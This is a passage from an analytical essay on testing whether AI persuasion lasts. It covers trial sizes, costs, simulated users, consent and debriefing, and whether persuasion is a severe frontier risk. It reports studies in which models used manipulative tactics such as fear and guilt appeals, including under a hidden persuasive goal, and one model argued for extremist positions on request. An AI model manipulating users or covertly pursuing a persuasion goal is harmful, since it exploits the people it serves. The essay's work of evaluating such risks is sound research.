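| Whether the effect has leveled off at 0.08 after 12 weeks or kept decaying to 0.013 | 0.067 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Advantage of the character over text, if it is 0.10 at first and 40% persists | 0.04 | 9,800 | 14,000 |

Three groups of 3,500 come to 10,500 people, only slightly more than Google DeepMind recruited for its nine experiments. A developer can therefore find out whether a generated character has a lasting effect, but testing whether a moderate advantage over text lasts would take a larger trial than almost any in this field (last row). If the character's advantage on the day is 0.20, at the low end of what headsets add in matched comparisons, the follow-up needs only 2,450 people per group.

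The numbers in the table apply when researchers compare only the final answers. Adjusting for each person's answer before the experience removes some of the variation between people and multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls from 2,450 people to about 1,250. This adjustment is the easiest improvement to make, and it works best for stable opinions that people already hold.

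Researchers should analyze dropout as well as recruit extra people to offset it. They should report how many people each group lost, and whether those who had changed their minds on the first day were more or less likely to return. A headset group may lose more people than a text group because of motion sickness. Researchers can then estimate how far dropout could have skewed the result, as with the checkpoint film. If the effect is 0.08 among the 70 percent who return, the missing people would need an average effect of about −0.19 to bring the overall effect to zero.

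### Cost and release dates

Money is not the main obstacle. If participants earn $12 an hour and the first session, including its questions, takes 30 minutes, paying 10,500 people would cost $63,000. Two short follow-ups at $1 each would bring the total to about $80,000. Daily sessions are much more expensive, since twenty of them would cost $120 per person, or $420,000 for a group of 3,500, but that is still little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

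Large studies are harder to run with headsets. If each headset can handle eight people a day, a laboratory with ten headsets would need nearly nine weeks to test 3,500 people. Studies on ordinary screens avoid this problem, and most users will probably encounter the characters and worlds there anyway.

The main constraint is time. The trial takes at least 16 weeks, with four weeks of sessions and 12 of follow-up, and the developer may have a newer model by then. Google DeepMind requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, but it can skip a full assessment for later versions that add no meaningful new capabilities.

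A developer could work around this by running the long trial on its current model and using the resulting persistence ratio to interpret the next model's same-day scores. The ratio might not carry over, especially if the new model adds a voice or a memory. So the developer should also enroll people in a trial of the new model before release, publish the same-day results, and keep following participants after the release. It should commit to the follow-up before seeing the first results, and it would have to decide in advance what it will do if the effect lasts, such as shortening sessions or limiting what the character remembers.

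### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A cheaper option is to have a second AI model play the user, which lets the developer run thousands of conversations overnight without risk to anyone. The evidence so far suggests that these conversations do not predict well what happens with people.

Akbulut's team compared real dialogues about public policy with artificial ones they had generated, and the model used manipulative tactics more often in the artificial ones. The researchers think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. If so, a simulated user can distort the results before persuasion is even measured, because the model being tested adapts to it.

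The number of manipulative tactics is also a poor measure of their effect. When explicitly told to manipulate, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually changed people's beliefs and behavior about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but people who encountered them were less likely to move toward the model's position. A test that counts tactics would therefore rate a clumsy, frightening model as more dangerous than a pleasant, more persuasive one. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind found no sign that this made it more effective with people.

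Another test that is easy to run checks whether a model will try to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusals reduce the damage a persuasive model can do. But a model that refuses to recruit for extremists may still try to persuade a lonely user to buy another subscription.

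Simulated users are least useful for measuring how long persuasion lasts. Between a conversation and a follow-up, a person sleeps, forgets, reads the news and argues with friends. A simulated user is only told that a month has passed, so its answer reflects what the model has learned about how people forget. Developers can reasonably use simulation to find the instructions that make a system most persuasive, then test that version on people. Before relying on simulation for more, they could use it to repeat experiments that have already measured real people after a month and check whether the results match.

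### Consent, harmless topics and debriefing

When the persuasion is open, researchers can probably tell participants the purpose of the test when asking for consent. People who know that an AI will try to influence them may resist, but the AI that Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants knew its aim. Testing hidden influence still requires some deception, which an independent ethics board has to approve. An internal board led by outside academics reviewed Google DeepMind's studies.

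People who have daily sessions with a character can become attached to it, as some did to the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Researchers should tell participants this beforehand, and also that they will lose access to the character.

To avoid harm, Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements, investment funds and charities in their experiments, and told participants the truth afterwards. This works well for a test that ends the same day, but less well when participants are tested again later, because people don't see advertisements for an invented supplement or hear a friend's opinion of it. Nothing in their daily lives reinforces or contradicts the new belief, so the persistence ratio may be too high or too low. A real topic with low stakes, such as choosing products with less packaging, would be better for a follow-up.

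Tests limited to safe topics also leave out the most concerning situations. The experiments by Akbulut's team did not cover mental health, companionship or romance, where a character with a face and a memory might have the most influence. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

The hardest problem is debriefing, in which researchers tell participants the truth about the study. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Correcting participants therefore protects them but also removes the effect that a follow-up is meant to measure.

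Waiting until the last follow-up to debrief participants would preserve the effect, but they would live with a false belief for months, and some would never learn the truth. If 30 percent of 10,500 people drop out, 3,150 will miss the final session, and many of them won't read a debriefing email.

The best approach is to avoid false claims altogether. Researchers can choose a policy question on which reasonable people disagree and have the AI use accurate facts to argue one side to half of the participants and the other side to the rest. Nobody needs a correction, and the shifts in opinion should roughly cancel out. Researchers still have to tell participants that the AI was trying to persuade them. Telling a random half on the first day and the rest at the end would show how much this disclosure weakens the effect.

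If a test requires false claims, the researchers should correct them at once and measure how much influence remains. The result shows whether people can recover from the influence, but not how long it would last without a correction.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

OpenAI justifies dropping the category by arguing that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reserves its tracked categories for harms that are immediate or irreversible. The evidence on persistence supports this argument somewhat. Most of the effect of a single political conversation fades within months, and corrections can reverse even a belief in a conspiracy theory. People also hear from competing persuaders, who may use AI themselves.

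Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators rather than a core risk. Mowshowitz accepts that much of the response has to come from society but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from testing. He has a point about the old definition, because a system that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest would be extremely dangerous even if its influence lasted only an hour. That is long enough for someone to transfer money or hand over a password. No experiment has come close to showing such an ability, but the danger is a reason to keep testing for it.

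The number of people reached also strengthens the case for keeping the category. Where opinion is evenly split, a lasting shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves about 1.2 percent of people from one side to the other. If 10 million people had the conversation, about 120,000 would switch sides. That could decide a close election, although no single conversation would look alarming.

Google DeepMind's position is more defensible than either extreme. It keeps the threshold but recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But slow harm leaves time to respond only if someone is measuring it, and a test that ends with the chat session can't detect a change that builds up over a month. Google DeepMind could fix this by including a delayed measurement in the threshold, such as the effect on observed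 behavior 12 weeks after the last session.
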